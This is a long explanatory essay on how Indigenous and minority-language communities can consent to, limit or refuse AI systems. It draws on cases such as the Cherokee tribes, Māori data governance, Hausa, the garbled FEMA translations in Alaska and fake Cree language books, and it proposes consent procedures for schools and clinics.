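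A fair rule would let each of the three Cherokee tribes decide about its own recordings, but require all three to agree before a company advertises an officially approved Cherokee model. Otherwise, a company could get permission from one tribe and present it as the consent of all Cherokee people. One tribe could then block approval of a tool the other two want. In that case, the company could name the two tribes that approved it and leave out the third tribe's recordings.

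The same difficulty can arise when a language community spans state borders. South Sámi speakers in Norway and Sweden elect different Sámi parliaments, so neither parliament can consent for all of them.

### Speakers who disagree or live elsewhere

Speakers within one nation also disagree, and many may not know enough about AI to have a firm opinion. Anadisgoi reports that 74% of participants in a study of Cherokee citizens were unfamiliar with AI or had only a surface-level understanding of it. A referendum held without first explaining AI would have revealed little about citizens' informed views.

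An elected government can settle most disagreements, as it does on other matters. It should be more careful when a citizen wants to donate recordings against its wishes. A nation can reasonably forbid citizens from donating its ceremonial songs, but a ban on sharing everyday speech would give officials a lot of power over what people do with their own voices. It seems better to let individuals share ordinary speech while the nation keeps control of its archives and of any claim to speak for the language.

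Some decisions may also belong to groups smaller than the tribe. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) quotes the technologist Amber Craig on plans at Papawai Marae to recover data about its land and water and store them on its own land. The Māori Data Governance Model allows for decisions at this level, since it recognises the sovereignty of *hapū* (subtribes) as well as iwi. But if an iwi gave an AI company access to such data without asking the hapū, it would repeat the state's mistake on a smaller scale.

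People who have moved away from their nation are easy to overlook. *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (Baysa, Lopez and Fred) describes the Tucson Indian Center, which has provided health care, job training and other services to Native people in the Arizona city since 1963. For years, the centre collected nearly all its data to answer other people's questions, which it is now trying to change. It could decide whether to let an AI system read its intake forms, but it couldn't approve a Navajo speech model, because Navajo speakers didn't choose it to govern their language.

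A nation can give citizens who live elsewhere a say by letting them vote. The Cherokee Nation, for example, reserves two council seats for citizens outside its reservation. But a nation's laws have limited reach in a distant city, where a state government may be more useful. The Native Nations Institute's *ADHS and Tribal Nations advance Indigenous Data Sovereignty Policy* describes rules that Arizona's health department adopted in April 2026. The rules reaffirm Tribal Nations' rights over health data and apply to contractors who handle data for the department. A contractor that used these data to build a health chatbot would have to follow the rules even in Phoenix.

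### Sacred knowledge that few people hold

Even a unanimous council may not be entitled to release knowledge that belongs to a few families or ritual experts. Kukutai and colleagues named their Model's vision after Hine-Raraunga but left out the stories and genealogy associated with her because they considered these inappropriate for a report that would circulate widely outside the Māori world.

The people who keep restricted knowledge should be able to refuse its use even if the wider nation has approved a project. They shouldn't have to justify the refusal in detail, because the explanation could reveal what they are trying to protect. An archive could let them mark a recording as closed. Someone could falsely claim to be a keeper, so the nation still needs a trusted group of elders to settle disputes in private.

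Outsiders can also be too cautious about ceremonial matters. The Cherokee Nation has used AI scanning to 3D-print turtle shells for stomp dances, as an alternative to using turtles. A company that refused all ceremonial work would not have offered this.

### Who could decide for Hausa?

No government represents all Hausa speakers. Nigeria's government also answers to voters who speak hundreds of other languages, and it isn't accountable to Hausa speakers in Niger. Niger's military government took power in a coup in 2023, so Hausa speakers there can't vote it out.

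Masakhane works across borders. It began in 2019 as a volunteer network that researches language technology for African languages, and its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. In 2021 its members released MasakhaNER, which tests whether software can find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. Native speakers labelled the articles, which are in ten African languages, including Hausa.

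Masakhane has considerable influence because developers use its tests to compare their systems. Members who dislike a decision can leave or publish a competing test. That is a sensible way to run a research network, but it doesn't entitle Masakhane to license Hausa to a company, or refuse to, on behalf of Hausa speakers, most of whom have probably never heard of the network.

Hausa speakers as a whole are not an Indigenous people. There is still a case for extending Indigenous data sovereignty to Hausa, because colonial rule held the language back too and foreign companies can profit from Hausa recordings without giving much in return. But someone would have to exercise the right on behalf of Hausa speakers, and a government would be the most likely to claim it. That government could then use the right against smaller peoples in its territory, who need protection more.

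Hausa speakers have other grounds for demanding a say:

| Basis | Who could use it | What it could achieve | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour rights | People paid to record, translate or rate Hausa | Fair pay and limits on reuse | Speakers whose words a crawler copied |
| Consumer protection | Users and regulators | Stop a company from advertising Hausa support that doesn't work | How the company got its data |
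| Privacy and copyright | Identifiable speakers and copyright holders | Some control over a person's own voice or text | The language as a whole |
| Democratic control | Voters and legislators | Require public testing before a ministry deploys a system | Most private products, and minorities that lose votes |

Consumer protection deserves more attention than it gets. A regulator could ask a company what evidence it has that its assistant works in Hausa without first deciding who owns the language. If a clinic's chatbot gave dangerous answers, the regulator could also act for people who had never contributed a recording.

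None of these grounds would let one body refuse an AI system on behalf of every Hausa speaker. This is probably good, since such a body could deny tens of millions of people a tool many of them want.

### When a state claims "sovereign AI"

A government that wants independence from foreign AI companies may also claim to act for everyone in the country. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, distinguish four things that states mean by sovereignty:

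- controlling what crosses their borders
- exercising authority at home
- keeping outside powers out of their affairs
- gaining recognition from other states

Yew and colleagues discuss OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) as a question of authority within a country, because First Nations asserted it against the Canadian government's own claims. If Canada moved all its First Nations recordings from an American company's servers to a public data centre in Ottawa, the country would have more control over data crossing its border, but First Nations would still not possess their recordings.

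A state may also want its AI to repeat the official view of history. Yew and colleagues describe how GPT-4 contradicted the South Korean government's position by describing the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed, and how this encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. With a national model, a state can also impose its own account of history on an Indigenous people whose land it took.

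Companies now sell "sovereign" AI to governments and communities, and Yew and colleagues fear that the sellers will get to define what "sovereign" means. A tribe considering such a product would need to know whether it could take its data and model elsewhere, because it would not have sovereignty over them if it couldn't.

National programmes can still serve languages that companies neglect. In September 2025 India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs released a trial version of Adi Vaani, a translation app for four Adivasi languages, Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. People who can now read a health notice in Gondi benefit regardless of who owns the app.

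A ministry cannot consent on behalf of the Gond people. Tribal research institutes that answer to state governments helped develop the app Adi Vaani. If officials later treated the app's language data as a national resource and licensed it to companies, Gond speakers would have no obvious body through which to refuse. They would also struggle to assert Indigenous rights, because the Indian government has long maintained that all Indians are indigenous.

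New Zealand's census suggests a better arrangement. As Kukutai and colleagues recount, the 2018 census missed more than 30% of Māori, and the statistics agency filled the gaps with other government data. For the 2023 census, the government paid two groups of iwi to lead the collection in their own areas, the first time the agency had let iwi run part of an official statistical exercise. A language programme could similarly pay Gond or Bhil organisations to collect recordings, and go further by letting them keep the recordings and decide who may use them. The ministry would then be funding recordings it couldn't use without those organisations' permission.

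## How can a community approve, limit or refuse an AI system?

A community's refusal is effective when someone needs its agreement, such as a school district that has promised not to buy a chatbot without it. Offering a chatbot to the general public doesn't require that agreement, so a refusal can't keep chatbots that use the community's language out of app stores. It can still affect what schools, clinics and governments use.

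### Did AI garble the Alaska disaster forms?

In September 2022 the remains of Typhoon Merbok damaged homes and fishing camps along Alaska's west coast. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company, Accent on Languages, to translate information about disaster aid into Yugtun (Central Yup'ik), which has about 10,000 speakers, and Iñupiaq, which has about 3,000.

*Lost in translation* (2023), the original report by KYUK, a local public radio station, describes the result. The station's translator, Julia Jimmie, and other speakers couldn't understand the Yugtun. One document had a sentence about a dog running away from a curtain where the English had "State News Desk". An "Iñupiaq" brochure was in the script of Inuktitut, a language of northern Canada, and Inuktitut speakers couldn't make sense of it either.

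People now often cite this as an AI failure. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine call the text "believed to be AI-translated" and refer readers to KYUK, whose report doesn't mention AI. The linguist Gary Holton traced whole phrases to folklore and interviews collected in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. He believes somebody took words from these sources and put them in a random order. *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (Thiessen, 2023) adds that the sources were available on the Alaska Native Language Center's website.

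Human copying is therefore the more likely explanation. The forms were circulating by October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and a translation program would probably not produce phrase after phrase from one obscure book. Machine translation could still explain some of the material, such as the Inuktitut brochure, whose source is unknown. The company never explained what had happened, so nobody has shown that AI caused the errors.

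The incident is still a warning about AI because FEMA had no reliable way to notice the problem. One spokesperson thought the Iñupiaq looked "hieroglyphic", but the agency sent translations to radio stations and newspapers. High Country News reported in 2023 that agency staff rarely check finished translations. A Yugtun speaker with the power to reject the text would have stopped it within minutes, whether a person or a machine had written it.

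FEMA said nobody lost aid because of the errors. Tara Sweeney, an Iñupiaq former official whose mother was beaten at school for speaking her language, called the forms a painful reminder of that history.

### The language books on Amazon

The evidence of AI use is stronger for a series of books on Plains Cree, Ojibwe and Blackfoot, which sold for 45 to 65 Canadian dollars each, according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*. Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, looked at a sample of the book on adjectives and found most words mistranslated or invented. For example, *nikan*, which means "in the front", appeared as "all". Lewis added that Cree doesn't fully have adjectives, so the book's subject was also doubtful.

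APTN ran the book's introduction through three AI detectors, and all three rated it 100% AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and this result doesn't establish where the Cree words came from. But the supposed author, "Thomas Bear", could not be traced and the book number was unregistered, which also suggests a cheap automated product. In ALTLab's *AI* (2024), a member of the University of Alberta's language laboratory describes asking a chatbot for the ten most common Cree verbs. The researcher feared somebody could ask for 1,000 instead and produce similar gibberish for any language.

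Amazon removed the adjectives book and several others after APTN contacted the company. Similar titles stayed on sale. An Ojibwe series became unavailable after complaints, then returned under new listings. Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* lists Inuktitut and Yurok among the other languages affected.

FEMA could have refused to pay for its forms unless Yup'ik speakers approved them. The seller of the Cree book was anonymous and asked nobody for approval, so Cree speakers could only complain about each listing after it appeared.

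### Free, prior and informed consent as a procedure

Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, states are to consult Indigenous peoples in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before taking administrative measures that may affect them. A decision to put a chatbot in public schools could well be such a measure. States and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether this wording gives Indigenous peoples a veto, so a community is safer if the school system promises it a veto in writing.

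Morgan Gray, a policy analyst and member of the Chickasaw Nation, told High Country News in 2025 what a tribal nation needs: complete information about how AI will be used and what tribal data it might use, time to consider the effects, and the right to refuse even a well-meant project. Neither Gray nor the First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors, who want consent to continue throughout a project, set out a full procedure, but a workable one might look like this:

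| Stage | The school, clinic or agency | The community |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Names the system, its maker, its purpose and the alternatives, before signing anything | Decides who will examine the offer and how long they need |
| Evidence | Supplies test results, data terms and access to the system | Has its own speakers test it |
| Decision | Waits, without using the system in the meantime | Approves, limits, tries or refuses it |
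| Record | Puts the decision in the contract | Keeps a copy and chooses whether to give reasons |
| Monitoring | Reports serious errors and planned changes | Can suspend the system |
| Fresh consent | Asks again before an important change takes effect | Makes a new decision |

Consent is informed only if the evidence concerns the proposed use. A Yup'ik school would learn very little from an average score across 50 languages. The school needs results for the exact model version in its own variety of Yup'ik, with the serious mistakes listed separately and the number of test questions stated.

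Suppose they asked 200 typical questions and found no dangerous answers. This sounds reassuring, but if 1.5% of all answers were dangerous, the chance of seeing none in the test would still be:

0.985^200 ≈ 0.05

So a true rate of nearly 1.5% would be hard to rule out. At that rate, if pupils asked 2,000 questions a day, they would get nearly 30 dangerous answers. A committee might accept that rate of mistakes in spelling but not in advice about medicines.

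Even when a community has approved an AI system, the individuals who use it should still be told about it. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a proposal for sub-Saharan Africa, would have clinics tell patients in their primary language that a computer has analysed their data and that they can ask for a human review. A health worker could say this aloud, which would help patients who can't read a long form. The same rule would work in a clinic for Hausa speakers, where there is no Indigenous people to give collective consent.

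The community should record a refusal as precisely as an approval, with the product, version, proposed use and date. Otherwise the company could rename the product and claim that nobody had refused it. The record should also state when the company may ask again. If the community has to repeat its refusal every month, its volunteers will eventually get tired, and it is hardly free to refuse. Giving reasons for a refusal can help the developer fix a problem, but it should be optional.

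Model updates are the hardest part to manage. The Māori computer scientist Te Taka Keegan complained to The Tyee (2019) that Google's translation system gathered data and changed automatically, mostly not for the better. "We haven't had any input into that change," he said. A school could approve a chatbot in September and have a different one by January because the provider can update the model remotely.

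It would be practical to ask the committee for fresh consent when the company changes the model or wants to use people's data differently, when the system gets a new task or new users, or after a serious error. Asking after every security fix would exhaust the committee, which could instead let minor updates through if a repeat of its test found no new serious mistakes.

### A chatbot for Yugtun schools

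Suppose a company offers a school district in western Alaska a chatbot that answers pupils' questions in Yugtun. The tribes concerned have already chosen a language committee that includes fluent speakers. The district promises in writing not to buy anything the committee refuses, and gives the committee 90 days to decide.

The committee could start with the First Peoples' Cultural Council's *Check Before You Tech!*, a checklist for choosing language apps and software. Its first question is how the technology will meet the community's goal, and the next is whether the community has considered solutions that don't use technology. Other questions cover whether the tool works offline, how the provider will ask permission to use or change data, and how the community will get its data back if it switches providers.

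The checklist gives the example of an online dictionary, which is useful to fluent teachers but won't teach a beginner to speak. The difference between these users matters even more with a chatbot that makes mistakes, because a fluent teacher can correct a wrong word ending on a worksheet, while a beginner may memorise it.

Three teachers then put 200 questions to the chatbot, many of them from pupils. The committee has five possible decisions, one of which it can make only after the chatbot is in use:

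| Decision | When it would make sense | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Mistakes are rare and minor, and the data terms are acceptable | Schools use the named version until a review after one year |
| Limited use | Teachers can catch the mistakes but pupils can't | Teachers draft worksheets with it, and pupils don't use it |
| Trial | The results are promising, but the committee needs to see real lessons | Two schools use it for one term |
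| Refusal | It often invents words, or the company insists on training on pupils' chats | The district doesn't buy it |
| Withdrawal | An approved version gets worse, or the company breaks its terms | The district switches it off and the company deletes the chats |

If the teachers found that the chatbot answered fluently but often got word endings wrong, limited use would probably be the best choice. It would save some preparation time without exposing beginners to the errors. The committee could also exclude Chevak, where people speak the related variety Cup'ik, until someone had tested the chatbot there.

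A trial needs to end automatically. If the chatbot stays on until somebody objects, teachers will build lessons around it, and the committee will come under pressure to approve what the schools already use. The contract should therefore stop the trial at the end of term unless the committee renews it.

If a community withdraws its approval, the company can delete the pupils' chats but may not be able to remove their effect on a model already trained on them. The contract should therefore forbid such training from the first day. Teachers should also keep lessons that work without the chatbot. Parents could opt their own child out of an approved system, but a single parent couldn't approve one for the whole district.

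### Which proposals would strengthen refusal?

In June 2026 the First Peoples' Cultural Council and its co-authors published ten questions for technology companies. In short, they ask:

1. What does the company intend to build, and how does it get free, prior and informed consent?
2. Where did its training data come from, and how does it treat "public domain" material?
3. What are its policies on consulting communities while it develops and publishes models?
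4. Do its policies match OCAP, FAIR and CARE?
5. Does it build lasting relationships with communities or only consult them for short projects?
6. Do qualified speakers test its models before release, and do they have a mandate from their community?
7. Who decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks?
8. How does it prevent the release of poor models and respond to objections?
9. How does it pay communities and share the benefits?
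10. What has it done for Indigenous languages so far, and why?

Questions 6 and 8 are the most useful for a school or clinic because they ask for evidence and a way to complain. But a company could answer question 8 by describing a feedback form. The list has no direct question about whether the company would withdraw a model if the community refused it, or whether an update would require new consent. A community should add both. Companies have no duty to answer, though a public buyer could refuse to consider those that don't.

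In September 2026, Gio Lugo Miole and Jonghwi Park of the United Nations University made four demands in the UN's magazine, *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2026). They want AI policy to treat Indigenous data sovereignty as a legal and ethical requirement. When institutions break data down by group, they should follow Indigenous-led protocols, which include asking who "has the power to say no". Consent should cover an AI system's design, deployment, evaluation and revision. Indigenous people should also sit on the bodies that set standards, audit systems and decide which kinds of AI are acceptable.

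Miole and Park add that some knowledge should not be digitised at all. Their inclusion of revision matters because it would cover the January update in the school example. However, their article is an opinion piece that doesn't commit the UN or the university, and they don't explain what would happen to a company that ignored a refusal.

Rising Voices, a programme of the media network Global Voices, held a workshop in Chiapas, Mexico, that focused on what people need before they can decide about AI. Its *Who decides if and how AI is used?* describes how fifteen activists for Mayan languages first took two online sessions, one on how AI works and one on accountability. They then met for three days in May 2026 to choose topics, debate their opinions and write messages for their own communities.

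The participants, fifteen digital activists, wanted a limit on the use of AI and time to pause, because they felt others had thrown them into it and told them to "just figure it out". They concluded that communities should understand AI before anyone runs workshops that simply encourage its use. They were also curious about what it could do for teaching and preserving their languages. They can't make this decision for millions of Mayan speakers, and they didn't claim to. But learning about AI first is sensible, because a community that learns about it only from the seller's training course will struggle to give informed consent.

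Australia's Relational Futures project asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about AI more generally. Thirty-six people answered an online survey and 22 joined yarning circles, a form of group conversation (Carlson and Worrell, *Relational Futures*). *Been briefed* (Bledsoe, 2026), a summary of the report, describes high use of AI but mixed confidence in it. *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes limited trust and, in many cases, a clear willingness to refuse AI, though participants did not reject technology outright.

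The researchers showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder" that might give cultural advice. Participants asked whom it would speak for and whom it would answer to. People trust elders partly because of the elders' relationships and obligations, which a chatbot can't have. Making the chatbot more accurate wouldn't resolve this objection, so a community could reasonably refuse an AI elder while approving a transcription tool that uses the same model.

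The survey is too small to measure how common these opinions are. Even a random sample of 36 would have a margin of error of up to 16 percentage points. The project's recommendations, in *Relational futures*, include formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people, stronger regulation of AI in health, policing and social services, and clear limits on the use of AI in care. Regulation would give a refusal more force than a list of questions would, but these are only recommendations.

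UNESCO has since supported a similar idea for data. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that on 21 October UNESCO published conclusions in favour of data commons, in which communities set the conditions for access to their linguistic and cultural data. The conclusions came from a meeting UNESCO had convened with Microsoft and The GovLab. A data commons would help a community refuse future training, but it wouldn't remove a language from an existing model.

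### What can a refusal still govern?

General-purpose AI systems become available in a community without the community deciding to adopt them. Mexico News Daily's *Indigenous languages including Maya, Zapotec and Nahuatl added to Google Translate* reports that Google added 110 languages to the free service at once. Zapotec alone is a family of more than 50 languages. A Zapotec town that objected could ask Google to remove its language, but residents could use the service whether or not Google agreed to discuss the request.

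The town could have more influence over public institutions:

| Use | What a refusal could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | An agency from buying the system | Staff who use private accounts |
| Schools | Use in lessons and marking | Pupils' phones at home |
| Clinics | Use for diagnosis or advice by staff | Patients who ask a chatbot themselves |
| Official translation | Publication without a speaker's approval | Readers who translate the English version |
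| Voice cloning | Use of a recorded speaker's voice by companies that have agreed to ask | Anonymous users of a downloaded model |

These limits matter most when people, such as a Deaf defendant on trial, can't easily stop using a system. In October 2026 Catherine Greenwood, who chairs New Zealand's sign language board, warned that misrepresented signs pose a very high risk in health care and trials. Dalton-Reedy (2026), in *Tāngata Turi raise alarms over AI risks to New Zealand Sign Language*, reports that the board wants more Deaf people, including Deaf Māori, involved in developing the technology. A court could require approval from qualified Deaf signers before any AI interprets, regardless of which systems are sold elsewhere.

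Official translation is also relatively easy to control because an agency has to put its name on the text. The agency could let translators use AI for a first draft but require a fluent speaker to approve the final version. This would let speakers refuse unchecked output, which is easier to enforce than a ban on the software.

Voice cloning copies a particular person, so a community could require a company to get permission from the speaker or the speaker's family as well as from the language authority. A council then couldn't approve cloning a dead person's voice against the family's wishes. This requirement wouldn't stop a stranger who already had a recording and free software from cloning the voice, though a platform could still remove the result.

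International rules don't yet protect Indigenous data adequately. Spotted Elk reports in Grist that the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact contains no protections for it. Communities therefore depend mostly on contracts, local law and the reputation of the companies involved.

### Has a company or government accepted a refusal?

There is no well-documented case of a major AI company removing a language from a released general-purpose model because the language's community refused. The closest case involving a large company is IBM's pause of the Guarani Mbya writing assistant, which was only a prototype, so IBM gave up little income. Amazon removed the Cree books after questions from journalists, and it was enforcing its own content rules rather than a decision by Cree speakers.

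FEMA has accepted some limits. By late 2025, it had told High Country News that it used only Alaska-based suppliers for Alaska Native languages and required a second quality check of every translation. These changes followed KYUK's reporting and a civil rights investigation. They would catch many bad translations, whether made by people or machines.

Tribes can't refuse an AI system if an agency won't tell them whether it is using one. FEMA didn't directly answer when asked whether it had rules on AI or Indigenous data sovereignty. After another typhoon struck in October 2025, a Minneapolis company that combines AI with human translators advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers, and FEMA wouldn't say whether it planned to hire the company.

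FEMA's earlier promise also shows why a community needs access to contracts. In January 2023 the agency told KYUK that it was no longer working with Accent on Languages. KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation after ‘unintelligible’ disaster relief application information* (2023) later reported nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with the company since September 2022. Some of these contracts may have predated the announcement, but a public register would have let people check.

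A tribal government can sometimes restrict an outside organisation without its cooperation. In 2022 the Standing Rock Sioux Tribal Council voted to banish a language nonprofit after the group copyrighted material from Lakota elders and tried to sell it back to tribal members in textbooks. Banishment can keep an organisation off the reservation, but it doesn't return the copyright or erase copies elsewhere.

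### What does refusal cost the speakers who want the tool?

*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023) reports that a strong majority of survey respondents thought a machine translation system for their language would be beneficial, especially for education and the language's status. About 77% said their community had no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders. One respondent wrote, "No one has the right to restrict the spread of the language."

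The paper still concludes that researchers can't assume every Indigenous group would agree. This is right, because willing participants in a survey can't give permission for a people that has said no. But outsiders can't assume refusal either, and a leader who rejects every tool may not speak for most members.

Google's *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) asks whether developers should build a model for a language just because they can. The native speakers interviewed for it were generally very enthusiastic, even about lower-quality translation. Google had an interest in that answer, and the speakers it could reach may have been unusually keen on technology. Still, a rough translation may be worth having for a message from a cousin, though perhaps not for a dosage instruction.

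The alternative to AI is sometimes no service at all. In 2023 High Country News found that Alaska's health department offered information in Spanish and Russian but in none of the state's Indigenous languages. If a community refuses an AI translator, the department could use the refusal as an excuse to keep offering nothing in that community's language. The community should therefore also demand another service, such as paid human translators, and the department should have to respond to both the refusal and the demand.

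Refusing a public system does less harm when people can still use a similar one privately. A Yup'ik teenager could practise with a chatbot at home even if the school had rejected it. Refusal in a remote clinic could do more harm, because an elder who speaks little English may have no interpreter and no private alternative. A monitored trial there, with a human interpreter available by phone, would probably be better than either full approval or a permanent ban.

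One participant in Relational Futures was most worried that "we get left behind". This is a good reason to set a review date for most refusals, since a system that invents words this year may write well in two years. But that worry doesn't justify accepting a system before it works, or reviewing the refusal of an AI elder every time the software improves.
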